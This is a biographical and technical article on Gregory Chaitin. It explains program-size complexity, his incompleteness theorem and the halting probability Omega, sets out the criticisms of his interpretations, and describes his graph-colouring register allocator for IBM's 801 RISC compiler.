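# Gregory Chaitin: his life, his work on algorithmic information, and his career at IBM and in Rio de Janeiro

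## Early life and the definition of randomness by program size, 1947 to 1969

Gregory John Chaitin (born 25 June 1947) is an Argentine-American mathematician and computer scientist. In the 1960s, Chaitin, Ray Solomonoff in Massachusetts and Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow independently defined the complexity of an object as the size of the smallest computer program that produces it. Their definition is the starting point of algorithmic information theory, the study of information and randomness through the size of computer programs. The definition makes precise what it means for a particular row of digits to be random, and Chaitin later used it to show how little a given set of axioms can prove. He began this work as a schoolboy in New York, before a career at IBM and, much later, a post in Rio de Janeiro.

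A bit string is a finite row of 0s and 1s, such as any digital file. A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. It is stored as a file, so it is also a bit string and has a length in bits. The program-size complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Li and Vitányi (1990), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications*, give the example of a string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones. About 55 bits are enough to describe it, because the description needs only the number of ones in binary and the digit to repeat. A string of the same length produced by coin tosses would almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself.

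### A New York childhood

Chaitin's parents were Argentine immigrants, and the family moved from Chicago to New York. Most of what is known about his youth comes from Chaitin himself, writing or talking decades later. In *Algorithmic Information Theory Some Recollections* (2007), he dates the family's return to Buenos Aires to 1966, the year he turned nineteen, and in the autobiographical essay that opens *Information-Theoretic Incompleteness* (1992), he writes that his adult life began there. Every school, library and museum he names from before 1966 is in New York. These accounts do not support his remark to the curator Hans-Ulrich Obrist in *The Creative Life* (2000), "I grew up in Manhattan and Buenos Aires," which suggests a childhood split between the two cities.

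In 1958, Chaitin found a small book called *Gödel's Proof*, by Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman, at the Donnell branch of the New York Public Library. He recalls in *Philosophical Mathematics* that he was eleven (Chaitin, 2023), and he wrote in *Scientific American* that the book had obsessed him (Chaitin, 2006).

Its subject is the failure of a plan by the German mathematician David Hilbert. A formal axiomatic system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, in an artificial language so exact that a machine could check whether a proof obeys the rules. A machine could therefore list every theorem by going through all sequences of symbols in order of length and keeping the valid proofs. Hilbert wanted one such system for all of mathematics. It had to be consistent, meaning that one can never prove both a statement and its negation, and complete, meaning that one can always prove one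 of the two. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that this is impossible even for the arithmetic of whole numbers. He constructed an arithmetical statement that amounts to "this statement is unprovable". In a system whose theorems are all true, that statement can be neither proved nor refuted, so the system is incomplete.

In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin (1997) admits that when he was young he could follow Gödel's argument step by step but never felt that he grasped it. He preferred Alan Turing's 1936 approach. Turing imagined a list of all possible programs, each with the endless row of digits it prints, if it prints one. Changing the first digit from the first program, the second digit from the second program and so on gives a number that differs from every number on the list, so no program prints it. One could try to compute this number by running the Nth program until its Nth digit appears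 and then changing that digit, but the program may never print an Nth digit, and there is no general way to find out beforehand.

It follows that no single program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Deciding this is called the halting problem, and incompleteness follows easily from the fact that it can't be solved. Suppose there were a complete system whose theorems were all true. For any program, the system would contain a proof that the program stops or a proof that it does not, and a machine listing all the theorems would eventually print the answer. Turing had just shown that no machine can do this, so no such system can exist.

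### A pin on the moon

In 1962, in his first year at the Bronx High School of Science, Chaitin sat the entrance exam for the Science Honors Program, which Columbia University ran for bright high-school students. One essay question was what to conclude from finding a pin on the moon. By Chaitin's account, he answered that somebody must have been there already. He reasoned that a pin has structure, so a small program could calculate it, whereas a natural object would have no such program. He added in passing that a random thing is one that no program smaller than itself can produce.

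The argument about pins is not very good, because a salt crystal is highly regular and nobody designed it. But the aside does not depend on the argument, and it already defines a finite bit string as random if no program smaller than the string outputs it when run without any input.

The story depends on Chaitin's own account. The closest support from the period is a remark in his 1966 paper, *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences*, that his informal thoughts about patternless sequences came before the mathematics, but he gave no year for them.

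He soon forgot the definition, because Columbia had given him computers to program and free access to its mathematics library. He was reading Edward F. Moore's work on how to identify a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states by feeding it inputs and watching the outputs. Chaitin wrote a program to do this, found that the task was easier than Moore had expected, and proved it. "An Improvement on a Theorem of E. F. Moore", which he wrote in high school, became his first publication when it appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Electronic Computers* in 1965.

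In the summer of 1964, between school and college, Chaitin looked for an infinite set of numbers with no infinite subset that is easier to generate than the whole, meaning either faster or with a smaller program. His paper on this, "On the Simplicity and Speed of Programs for Computing Infinite Sets of Natural Numbers", did not appear until July 1969. The same summer he found an incompleteness theorem of his own. For any formal axiomatic system, one can list the programs that can be proved within the system to return a number for every number given as input. From this list one can build a new program whose output grows faster than that of every program on the list. The new program also returns a number for every input, but the system cannot contain a proof of this, because the program would then be on the list and its output would have to grow faster than itself. Chaitin writes that he began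 to understand Gödel's theorem only after proving this.

Chaitin returned to the definition of randomness in the spring of 1965, during his first year at the City College of New York, when he was reading three works at once. One was *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which discusses the game of matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. The book advises players to toss the coin, because an opponent who knew a player's rule for choosing could work out the next move. As Chaitin remembers it, von Neumann and Morgenstern observed in a footnote that their theory seemed to need a world in which physical chance is real. Chaitin thought the theory could instead recommend a sequence of choices with no mathematical structure, provided that nobody could compute the sequence from the theory.

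Turing's 1936 paper supplied the idea that a thing may be well defined and still uncomputable. The third work, by Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, linked randomness to compression. In Shannon's information theory, a message is random when nobody can encode it more compactly. But Shannon's measure applies to a whole collection of possible messages and, as Li and Vitányi point out, does not determine how many bits any individual message needs. Chaitin saw that the most general decoder for a compressed message is a general-purpose computer. With that decoder, a message is random when no shorter program outputs it, which is what he had written in the exam.

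### Three ways to measure a program

He worked this out at eighteen, over the summer of 1965, while thinking in Central Park and going to films at the Museum of Modern Art. In the autumn, City College excused him from classes so that he could finish writing. The manuscript was as long as a small book, and he later split it in two and cut a good deal at the request of the editors of the *Journal of the ACM*, a leading computer science journal. The journal received the first part in October 1965 and published it in October 1966. The second, subtitled "Statistical Considerations", came out in January 1969, after a delay that Chaitin calls inexplicable.

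The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Chaitin began with Turing's machine, which has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its program is a table that gives an action and the next state for each combination of current state and scanned symbol. Chaitin defined the complexity of a string as the smallest number of states such a machine needs to write the string and halt.

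Chaitin needed to know how many bits a machine's table holds. A machine with N states and M symbols has NM entries, and naming the next state takes about log₂ N bits in each, so a large table holds about NM log₂ N bits. Some of these bits are redundant, because renumbering the states doesn't change what the machine does. In the 1966 paper, Chaitin redesigned the machine so that one entry per state could omit the number of the next state. This cut the total to about N(M − 1) log₂ N bits, and he proved that no further saving of this kind is possible. Singling out one string of length n takes n bits, so the n-bit strings that are hardest to compute need about n/((M − 1) log₂ n) states. For a million bits and three symbols, that is roughly 25,000 states.

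Next Chaitin left the redundancy in and restricted the jumps. In Turing's machine the next state can be any row of the table, but Chaitin now allowed only rows within a fixed distance. Each row then offers a fixed number of choices and holds a fixed number of bits, so the greatest complexity of an n-bit string grows in proportion to n. He found the proofs prettier. But with either kind of machine, he could not show that a small amount of structure in a string pulls its complexity below the maximum, as it should if "random" means having the greatest possible complexity, or nearly so.

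He solved this by measuring programs in bits instead of using tables. A program was now a bit string, with a prefix indicating which machine to imitate, followed by a program for that machine. In the published version, the computer first reads one extra bit. If it is 0, the computer prints the rest of the program unchanged, and if it is 1, it goes on to the prefix. The greatest complexity of an n-bit string is then exactly n + 1. No string needs a longer program, because a 0 followed by the string is a program for it. Programs of at most n bits cannot produce every n-bit string. Those that open with 0 print fewer than n bits, and only 2ⁿ − 1 programs of at most n bits open with 1, one too few for the 2ⁿ strings. After his labour with Turing machines, Chaitin thought this too easy, "like stealing candy from a baby".

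Chaitin's approach using binary programs also had a defect. To combine two programs, he had to add information marking where one ended and the next began, whereas with Turing machines he could join them end to end and get a program for both outputs. He did not fix this until 1974, and the fix led him to the halting probability, the chance that a program chosen by coin tosses eventually stops.

### Nearly every string is random

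Once programs are bit strings, counting them shows how common randomness is. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. Shortening one of them by 10 bits or more requires a program of at most 990 bits, and there are fewer than 2⁹⁹¹ of those, even if every bit string of length 0 to 990 counts as a program. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2⁹⁹¹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or fewer than 1 in 512, can be shortened this much. Fewer than 1 in 524,288 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

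Chaitin used the example of a scientist watching a closed system to explain why one should call the rest random. Each second, the scientist writes down a 1 if the system emits a ray of light and a 0 if it does not. If the best way to calculate the record is to copy it from a table, the scientist has found no law. If a short program reproduces thousands of digits, there is a pattern, and the shorter the program, the greater the pattern. Chaitin also proved that all blocks of a given length appear about equally often in his random strings, as one would expect from coin tosses.

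The 1966 paper also contains a proof that no program can calculate the complexity of every string. Chaitin gave it for the machines with restricted jumps, but it is easier to follow in bits. If there were such a program, one could use it to write another that goes through all strings of a million bits and prints the first whose complexity is at least a million. Such a string exists because there are fewer programs shorter than a million bits than there are strings of a million bits. The new program consists of the old one, a few fixed instructions, and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. If the total is a million bits or more, one can replace the million with a much larger number, because the program grows by only a few bits while the complexity of its output grows with the number itself. With a large enough number, the program is shorter than the complexity of the string it prints,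 which is a contradiction, since a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin regretted not having seen in 1965 that a theorem about the limits of proof follows immediately. He writes that he was so absorbed in randomness that he had forgotten about incompleteness, and he did not find that theorem until 1970.

### Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin

Solomonoff was first by several years. He had studied at the University of Chicago, where he discussed the problem of induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and he wanted a general method for predicting how a sequence will continue. In a technical report of November 1960, he proposed giving a sequence the prior probability 2⁻ⁿ if its shortest binary description has n digits, so that simpler sequences count as more likely. He used program size only as a means of defining this probability. In March 1964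 he published a long paper that includes what is now called the invariance theorem. Under this theorem, changing from one general-purpose programming language to another alters the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can always put an interpreter for the old language in front of the program. Without the theorem, a string's measured complexity would mainly reflect the choice of language.

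Kolmogorov came to the subject from the foundations of probability. In 1919 Richard von Mises had tried to define a random infinite sequence as one in which the proportion of 1s settles to a limit and no betting system can pick out a subsequence with a different limit. Alonzo Church made "betting system" precise by admitting only computable ones, but Jean Ville found that some standard laws of probability did not follow from the resulting definition. The definition also did not apply to finite sequences, the only kind found in practice. Kolmogorov published his definition for finite objects in the spring of 1965, together with the invariance theorem. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), he had begun lecturing on the subject in Moscow around 1961. He acknowledged Solomonoff's priority in print from 1968, and Solomonoff's papers began to attract much notice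 only then.

The *Journal of the ACM* received Chaitin's first paper some months after Kolmogorov's had appeared, in Russian, in a Soviet journal. Before his paper went to press, Chaitin added a footnote saying that he had since learned of Kolmogorov's, which put forward "essentially the definition offered here". The definitions do differ, because Chaitin's 1966 paper counts states of Turing machines, while Kolmogorov's measures in bits. Chaitin granted in the paper that the choice of machine might look arbitrary, but replied that both of the kinds he used led to precise definitions of randomness. By his account, his 1965 manuscript also contained the measure in bits, which is the same as Kolmogorov's and has the prefix that makes the invariance theorem work. That measure was not published until January 1969, nearly four years after Kolmogorov's paper and nearly five after Solomonoff's.

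Li and Vitányi name Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin, in that order, as inventors of the measure. They see a case for naming it after all three but keep "Kolmogorov complexity" because that name is established. Chaitin agrees that Solomonoff published first, but adds that Solomonoff did not propose a definition of randomness. This is fair if he means a formal definition, but Li and Vitányi find that Solomonoff discussed the randomness of finite strings informally, as well as the fact that complexity is uncomputable.

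In a 2021 interview with Mind Matters, Chaitin said that Solomonoff was interested in artificial intelligence and prediction, while his own interest was in whether a given string of bits has structure, and then whether anyone can prove the answer. Chaitin's most original work is on the question of proof, which neither Solomonoff nor Kolmogorov had made central to the subject.

In 1966 City College awarded him its Belden Mathematical Prize and the Gitelson Medal, "for the pursuit of truth". He left for Buenos Aires with his parents the same year and never took a degree. By 1967 he was working as a programmer for IBM Argentina and doing mathematics as a hobby. In August 1968 he presented a summary of his ideas at a symposium on applied mathematics in Buenos Aires. The last two papers he had written as a teenager came out in 1969, when he was twenty-one and twenty-two.

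## Limits of proof and the halting probability Omega

In 1970 Chaitin visited Rio de Janeiro and wrote a research report for the Pontifical Catholic University there on a result he had found in the summer of 1964. He had found that in any formal axiomatic system, there is a limit to how long one can prove that a computation must take. Chaitin recalls that while writing the report he realised that program size has a limit of the same kind, which is now known as Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. In any one system whose theorems are true, there is a number such that no particular string can be proved to have a program-size complexity above it, even though nearly every long string is random.

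He announced it the same year in an abstract for the American Mathematical Society. In October 1971 he presented a longer paper, "Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems", in New York, and the *Journal of the ACM* published an expanded version in 1974. The longer paper introduced a measure of a formal axiomatic system's complexity, the size in bits of the smallest program that lists all its theorems. If that program has N bits, Chaitin speaks of "N bits of axioms". In 1974 he sent Gödel a less technical paper on the subject. They had a short, pleasant telephone conversation and arranged to meet in Princeton, but Gödel cancelled at the last minute.

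### Elegant programs

The theorem is easiest to prove when stated in terms of what Chaitin calls elegant programs. A program is elegant if no shorter program in the same language has the same output. Every output has at least one elegant program, so there are infinitely many. But no program longer than N + c bits can be proved elegant from N bits of axioms. The constant c depends on the programming language and not on the axioms.

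Chaitin (2003), in *From Philosophy to Program Size Key Ideas and Methods*, assumes that every theorem of the system is true and then describes a program P that works as follows:

1. P contains the N-bit program that lists the theorems, plus c bits of fixed instructions, so P is N + c bits long.
2. P goes through the theorems until it finds one stating that some program Q, longer than N + c bits, is elegant.
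3. P runs Q and gives Q's output as its own.

If P ever finds such a Q, then P is a shorter program with the same output, so Q is not elegant and the theorem is false, which contradicts the assumption. P therefore searches forever, and the system has no theorem of this kind. The instructions must include the number c to specify how long Q must be, but c can be written in far fewer than c bits.

The proof is related to Berry's paradox, which Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, states using the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase itself describes that number in nineteen syllables, which is a contradiction. Chaitin avoids the paradox because his program searches for something provable and may not find it.

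There are finitely many programs of up to N + c bits, so one can prove only finitely many programs elegant from any fixed set of axioms. Proving more requires more axioms.

### Programs that mark their own end

In 1974 IBM invited Chaitin to spend a few months at its Watson laboratory in Yorktown Heights, near New York. There he fixed the problem that had kept him from joining two binary programs end to end. He required every program to be self-delimiting, which means that a computer reading it bit by bit can detect its end from the bits alone. No program can therefore be the beginning of a longer one.

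One can make any string self-delimiting by putting its length in front, in binary, with each digit doubled and the unequal pair 01 marking the end of the length. The string 1011 has length four, which is 100 in binary, so it becomes 11 00 00 01 1011. The computer reads pairs until it reaches the unequal one, then reads the four bits of the string.

With such programs, the complexity of two objects together is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus a constant. In Chaitin's version of the programming language LISP, a constant of 432 bits is enough. But the programs are also longer. Most N-bit strings need programs of about N + log₂ N bits, because the program has to supply the string's length as well as its contents.

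Chaitin also changed the definition of relative complexity, the size of the smallest program that computes y with the help of x. He now supplied the program with a shortest program for x instead of x itself. Writing H for complexity and H(y|x) for the complexity of y relative to x, he could then prove that

H(x, y) = H(x) + H(y|x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that never exceeds a fixed number of bits. Shannon's theory has the same equation without the error term. Chaitin therefore called his 1975 paper "A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory".

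Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, had also arrived at self-delimiting programs. In 2007 Chaitin wrote that Levin "claims to have published" the theory first, and replied that Levin had missed the new definition of relative complexity. Chaitin did not address Levin's claim to the programs themselves in that reply, but in 2023 he credited them to both himself and Levin, "c. 1974". In *Exploring Randomness and The Unknowable*, a 2001 review of two of Chaitin's books, the Finnish philosopher Panu Raatikainen cited Péter Gács's charge that Chaitin was "rewriting the history of the field" and found that it largely applied to these books too.

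### The halting probability

Suppose that a computer runs a self-delimiting program and that someone tosses a coin to supply each bit it reads. A particular program p, with |p| bits, comes up with probability 2^−|p|. The halting probability is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt:

Ω = Σ 2^−|p|, for every p that halts.

The sum is at most 1, because no sequence of tosses can begin with two different self-delimiting programs. Chaitin could not have defined Ω with his earlier programs, because the sum would have been infinite. On the computer in his 1969 paper, every string that starts with 0 is a program that halts. These make up half the strings of any length, so each length would add at least 1/2 to the sum.

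Suppose a toy machine's only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, and that only 0 and 110 halt. Then Ω = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, which is .101 in binary.

Someone who knows only the first two bits of Ω, .10, can find out which programs of up to two bits halt. They run all four programs side by side, adding 2^−|p| to a running total whenever a program p halts, until the total is at least .10, or 1/2. By then 0 has halted and 10 has not. If 10 halted later, it would add 1/4 and bring the total to at least 3/4, or .11. But Ω begins with .10, so it is less than 3/4, and 10 therefore never halts. If they also know the third bit, they can wait until the total is 5/8 and rule out 111 in the same way.

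The same method works for any n, so the first n bits of Ω are enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt. This is of little use on the toy machine, where Ω is an ordinary fraction. A real Ω needs a universal machine, one that can imitate every other self-delimiting machine when given the right prefix. Such a machine has infinitely many programs, and its halting problem is unsolvable. Running the programs still produces a total that climbs towards Ω, but there is no general way to know how close it is.

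Ω is also a very compact record of which programs halt. To find out which of 1,000 given programs halt, one needs to know only how many do, and can then run them all until that many have stopped. A number up to 1,000 takes 10 bits, so the 1,000 answers contain about 10 bits of information. Ω has no such redundancy, because the complexity of its first N bits never falls more than a fixed amount below N. It is therefore random by Chaitin's definition, even though the choice of machine fully determines its value.

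### How much of Ω one can prove

N bits of axioms can determine at most N + c bits of Ω. The proof for the opening bits resembles the one about elegant programs. Suppose one could prove what the first N + c bits are. A program of N + c bits could then search the theorems for those bits, use them to find every halting program of up to N + c bits, and print a string that none of these programs outputs. That string would have a complexity of more than N + c, but a program of N + c bits printed it, which is a contradiction. Chaitin proved that the theorem also holds for bits scattered through Ω, using an argument about probabilities in 1987 and one about program size in 1992.

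The constant c again depends on the machine. In 1998 Chaitin chose one whose programs consist of an expression in his own dialect of LISP followed by binary data. Chaitin (2002) reports in *Meta-Mathematics and the Foundations of Mathematics* that c is 15,328 for this machine, the number of bits in 1,916 characters of LISP.

Some bits of Ω can be known despite the theorem. In *Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond*, Calude describes how the first 63 bits of Ω for another machine were calculated by combining computation with mathematical proof. The calculation required finding all the halting programs of up to 84 bits, because programs longer than 63 bits can still change an earlier digit by carrying over.

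In 1987 Chaitin also translated Ω into the arithmetic of whole numbers. A Diophantine equation is one whose solutions must be whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich and James Jones had shown how to turn a program into an equation of this type, with variables allowed as exponents, that has exactly one solution if the program halts and none if it does not. Chaitin applied their method to a LISP interpreter running a program that computes better and better lower bounds on Ω. The result, by Chaitin's account, is a 200-page equation with thousands of unknowns and a parameter k. It has infinitely many solutions if the kth bit of Ω is 1 and finitely many if it is 0. Roughly speaking, each lower bound whose kth bit is 1 supplies a solution. The kth bit eventually stops changing as the bounds rise towards Ω, so there are infinitely many solutions only if it settles at 1.

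Chaitin asked whether the number of solutions is infinite, rather than whether any exist, because the answers to a long list of existence questions are redundant, whereas the bits of Ω are not. Whether an equation has a solution is a halting question, since a program can try all the possibilities and stop at the first success.

### "True for no reason"

Leibniz held that if something is true, it is true for a reason. Chaitin argues that in mathematics the reason is a proof, and that a proof does not count if it assumes the result or something equally complex. Proving the values of N bits of Ω takes about N bits of axioms, so he describes the bits of Ω as "true for no reason". He concludes that mathematics is "quasi-empirical", a term he takes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He thinks mathematicians should be more like physicists and sometimes adopt an axiom that is not self-evident, if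 experience supports it and it has useful consequences. Gödel had suggested the same for set theory in 1947. Chaitin's own candidate for such an axiom was P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

Raatikainen objects that there is a reason why each bit of Ω is 0 or 1, namely that certain programs halt and others do not. In a mailing-list post titled *Interpretation of Chaitin's Work*, Raatikainen (2006) added that one can prove each such fact in some axiom system. Within a single system, he argued, Gödel's theorem already provides truths that the system cannot prove, without Ω.

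Chaitin's rule against assuming what one wants to prove is a fair answer to the point about other axiom systems, at least for a long run of bits, but it is weaker for a single bit. The theorem allows axioms to determine up to c more bits than their own size, and the 63 known bits have proofs. Only the sequence as a whole has no simpler explanation, and the phrase "true for no reason" obscures this difference.

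The case for new axioms is similarly incomplete. Chaitin's theorems show that no fixed set of axioms is enough for all of mathematics, but not that any conjecture mathematicians care about needs a new one. Fermat's last theorem is also a halting question, because a program could search for a counterexample, and Andrew Wiles proved it without adopting a new axiom based on experiments.

Chaitin has also presented Ω as a worst case that gives the strongest possible version of Gödel's theorem. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, shows that it is not the strongest. Anyone who could answer every halting question could compute Ω, because Ω exceeds a given fraction exactly when the running total eventually passes it. They still could not decide, for every program, whether it halts on infinitely many inputs. Raatikainen also considers ordinary arithmetic with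 every true statement of the form "this program never halts" added as an axiom. One could then prove the value of every bit of Ω, but not a statement in combinatorics that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published in 1977, even though that statement is fairly simple and Chaitin's equation has 17,000 variables.

Chaitin noted in his 1987 book that Ω would be computable for someone who could answer all halting questions. His claim is better founded if it is about compression, since the bits of Ω cannot be derived from axioms containing substantially fewer bits.

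### Ten pounds of axioms

In *Godel's Theorem and Information* (1982), Chaitin argued that axioms cannot prove a theorem that contains more information than they do. He compared this to trying to get a twenty-pound theorem out of ten pounds of axioms. Incompleteness would then be "natural and widespread rather than pathological and unusual".

Taken literally, the comparison is wrong. The axiom that every number equals itself implies n = n for a random million-digit number n, a theorem far more complex than the axiom. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, points out that even the simplest axioms imply arbitrarily complex statements. The logician Torkel Franzén also rejected Chaitin's account of incompleteness in his 2005 book *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse*.

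Chaitin replied to this criticism that he had slightly oversimplified, and that he meant theorems asserting that a specific object has a complexity well above that of the axioms. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) quotes this reply and observes that it merely restates his incompleteness theorem. The reply is correct, but in making it Chaitin gives up the general principle that was supposed to explain why incompleteness is everywhere.

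A second objection is that the size of a set of axioms does not measure their strength. A huge, patternless list of axioms such as 5 = 5 and 823 = 823 is very complex, but the single axiom that every number equals itself is enough to prove more. The axioms of set theory are compact but are enough for almost all known mathematics.

Michiel van Lambalgen had raised a related problem in 1989, as Raatikainen recounts. Each system has a limit on how complex one can prove any string to be. Van Lambalgen argued that infinitely many systems of increasing strength, all between ordinary arithmetic and set theory, share the same limit. Nobody knew whether the limit for set theory was higher than the one for arithmetic. Raatikainen gives a more extreme example, which takes a very weak system of arithmetic and adds a finite list of true statements that certain programs never halt. With the right list,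 the extended system can still prove hardly any mathematics, but it has the same limit as second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics.

Joe Shipman defended Chaitin on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, saying it was an important insight that the strength of theories ultimately depends on their information content. Raatikainen (2001), in *Re: Chaitin*, quotes this defence and strongly disagrees. Van Lambalgen's and Raatikainen's examples refute Shipman's claim if it means that more complex axioms are always stronger. They don't contradict Chaitin's theorem, because N + c is only an upper limit and a system may fall far below it.

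The limit also depends on how one encodes programs. Raatikainen constructs an encoding for which one cannot prove, even in set theory, that any particular string has a complexity above zero. He constructs another for which one can prove complexities vastly greater than that of the axioms. What one can prove about Ω likewise depends on the choice of machine. Calude describes a universal machine, due to Robert Solovay, for which one cannot determine a single bit of Ω from the axioms of set theory. In *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness* (2002), Calude then proved that every Ω is the halting probability of some machine for which one can determine in set theory only the 1s before the first 0.

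Chaitin replies that the theory works for any universal machine, and that changing the machine alters complexities by at most a constant. He adds that computation time depends much more on the choice of computer. Raatikainen grants that his encodings are bizarre but denies that any encoding is the natural one. Chaitin is right that his theorems hold when the machine changes, but the constant can be larger than the complexity of the axioms, and Solovay's machine shows that the number of bits one can determine may be zero. N + c therefore cannot measure how much a set of axioms can prove.

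The remaining claim is that program size explains Gödel's theorem. Shipman found Chaitin's approach by far the easiest way to establish incompleteness. Raatikainen answered that a rigorous version has to encode both computing machines and the language of the system as numbers, while Gödel's proof has to encode only the language. In a further post, *Chaitin and Incompleteness*, Raatikainen accepted that an approach through computing machines has some appeal, but thought Turing should get the credit. Jeffrey Ketland was more favourable in *Re: Chaitin* (2001), where he called the theorem about Ω "rather neat" and thought it seemed to strengthen a known result.

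In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) examined a newer strategy for vindicating Chaitin, based on later extensions of his theorem. Porter judged it more promising than earlier attempts but concluded that it also fails. Porter proposed a more modest reading, in which the theorem shows that adopting a strong definition of randomness means losing the ability to certify that something is random.

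## Compiler engineer and author at IBM

Chaitin earned his living at IBM while he worked out these theorems. His 2007 timeline gives most of the dates. He joined IBM Argentina as a programmer in 1967, spent a few months of 1974 at the Watson laboratory, where he discovered Ω, and moved back to New York in 1975 to join the laboratory. From 1976 to 1985 he worked on software and hardware for a new kind of processor, the reduced instruction set computer (RISC). He returned to theory in 1986, when Cambridge University Press invited him to write a book.

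Chaitin probably left IBM after 2003, but the exact year is uncertain. The timeline runs to January 2007 and has no entry for his departure. He still had an IBM postal and e-mail address in 2003, and *How real are real numbers?*, first published in 2006, gives the laboratory as his affiliation. But the World Science Festival's *Gregory Chaitin* page describes him as emeritus there, and an emeritus researcher may keep using the affiliation.

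In *Retrospective*, a note for a 2003 reprint of his best-known compiler paper, Chaitin wrote that he had spent more than half of his career on practical work in computer technology. His years in Argentina and on RISC add up to about half of the time between 1967 and 2003, which roughly matches his account. In Mind Matters' *The Chaitin Interview III* (2021), he said that because IBM was paying him for industrial development, he could ignore the academic rule that only refereed papers count.

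### The 801 project

In 1974 an IBM team under John Cocke began to design a controller for telephone exchanges that could connect 300 calls a second. According to IBM's *Reduced instruction set computer (RISC) architecture*, this required three or four times the performance of the company's fastest mainframe. IBM cancelled the controller, but the team kept developing the processor and named it the 801, after the building they worked in.

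Processors of the time had many complicated instructions, which often took several clock cycles each. Cocke's team chose simple instructions that each took one cycle. They relied on the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, to combine them efficiently. Martin Hopkins, who worked on the compiler, later listed the principles of the 801 in *Compiling for the RISC System/6000 Branch Unit*. One was that compiler writers should help specify the machine.

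The plan depended on registers, the few fast storage slots inside a processor. The 801 did arithmetic only on values in registers and used separate instructions to load values from main memory and store them back. Register allocation, the choice of which values to keep in registers, had a large effect on speed because each needless load or store could leave the processor waiting. The compiler handled all of it, since the team wanted people to program the machine only in a high-level language, a variant of IBM's PL/I.

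Cocke recruited Chaitin to solve this problem. Chaitin recalls that everyone worked in one room and changed the hardware and software together. They left out some instructions that would have complicated register allocation. When they saw how well his allocator worked, they gave the machine 32 registers instead of 16.

### Registers as colours

Chaitin's method treats register allocation as graph colouring, an idea others had before him. *Improvements to Graph Coloring Register Allocation* (Briggs, Cooper and Torczon, 1994) traces the use of colouring to save memory back to a 1961 paper by S. S. Lavrov, and credits Cocke with proposing it for registers by the late 1960s. Chaitin, Cocke and four colleagues built the first complete allocator of this kind and described it in 1981. The allocator was slow when there were too few registers, and sometimes produced poor code. Chaitin presented a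 better method in *Register Allocation & Spilling via Graph Coloring* (1982).

The compiler first translates a program as if the machine had unlimited registers. It then builds a graph, a set of points called nodes with lines between some of them. Each node represents a value. A line joins two values if they are ever live at the same time, meaning the program has computed both and still needs both. Such values cannot share a register. If each register is a colour, the compiler has to colour the nodes so that no line joins two of the same colour. Before colouring, it looks for instructions that only copy one value to another. If no line joins the two values, it merges their nodes, and the copy becomes unnecessary.

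An exact method for colouring large graphs would have been far too slow, so Chaitin used a shortcut. Suppose there are 32 registers and a node has at most 31 neighbours. Whatever colours the neighbours get, at least one remains for that node, so the compiler can remove it and colour the rest first. Each removal leaves other nodes with fewer neighbours, and the compiler can often remove the whole graph this way. It then puts the nodes back in reverse order, giving each a colour that none of its neighbours has.

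If every remaining node has 32 or more neighbours, the compiler has to "spill" a value, which means keeping it in memory. It estimates how much spilling each value would slow the program by counting the instructions that compute or use the value, with those inside a loop counting ten times. It then divides this estimate by the number of neighbours the value's node still has and spills the value with the lowest result. This favours values that would slow the program little or that conflict with many others. The estimate also allows for values that are quicker to recompute than to reload.

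After choosing what to spill, the compiler adds instructions that store each spilled value and reload it before each use. The value still occupies a register briefly at those points, so the compiler must rebuild the graph and try again.

In an example with four values, lines join a, b and c to one another and d only to c. With three registers, the compiler can remove d, which has one neighbour. That leaves a, b and c with two neighbours each, so it can remove them too, say in that order. It then assigns registers in reverse order, giving register 1 to c, register 2 to b and register 3 to a. Finally, d can share register 2 with b, because its only neighbour is c.

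With two registers, the compiler can still remove d, but a, b and c have two neighbours each, so it is stuck. Suppose the program computes a, b and c in turn, uses b and c once each in a loop, uses a once after the loop, and then computes d and prints it with c. The costs are:

| Value | Computed | Used in the loop | Used after the loop | Cost | Cost divided by neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
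| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |
| c | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 6 |

The compiler spills a, which then needs a register only briefly before b and c exist, and again after the loop, when the program no longer needs b. Every line in the new graph connects to c, so c can have one register while the other values use the second at different times.

By 1982 the team had run thousands of programs through the compiler and regularly used it to compile itself. The compiler sometimes had to build more than one new graph to find a colouring, but it rarely needed many. In 2003 Chaitin called the method's success a triumph of "a simple mathematical idea over ad hoc hacking".

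The shortcut can spill a value unnecessarily. Suppose lines join four values in a square and there are two registers. Opposite corners can share a register, so two are enough. But every corner has two neighbours, so Chaitin's method can't continue without moving one value to memory.

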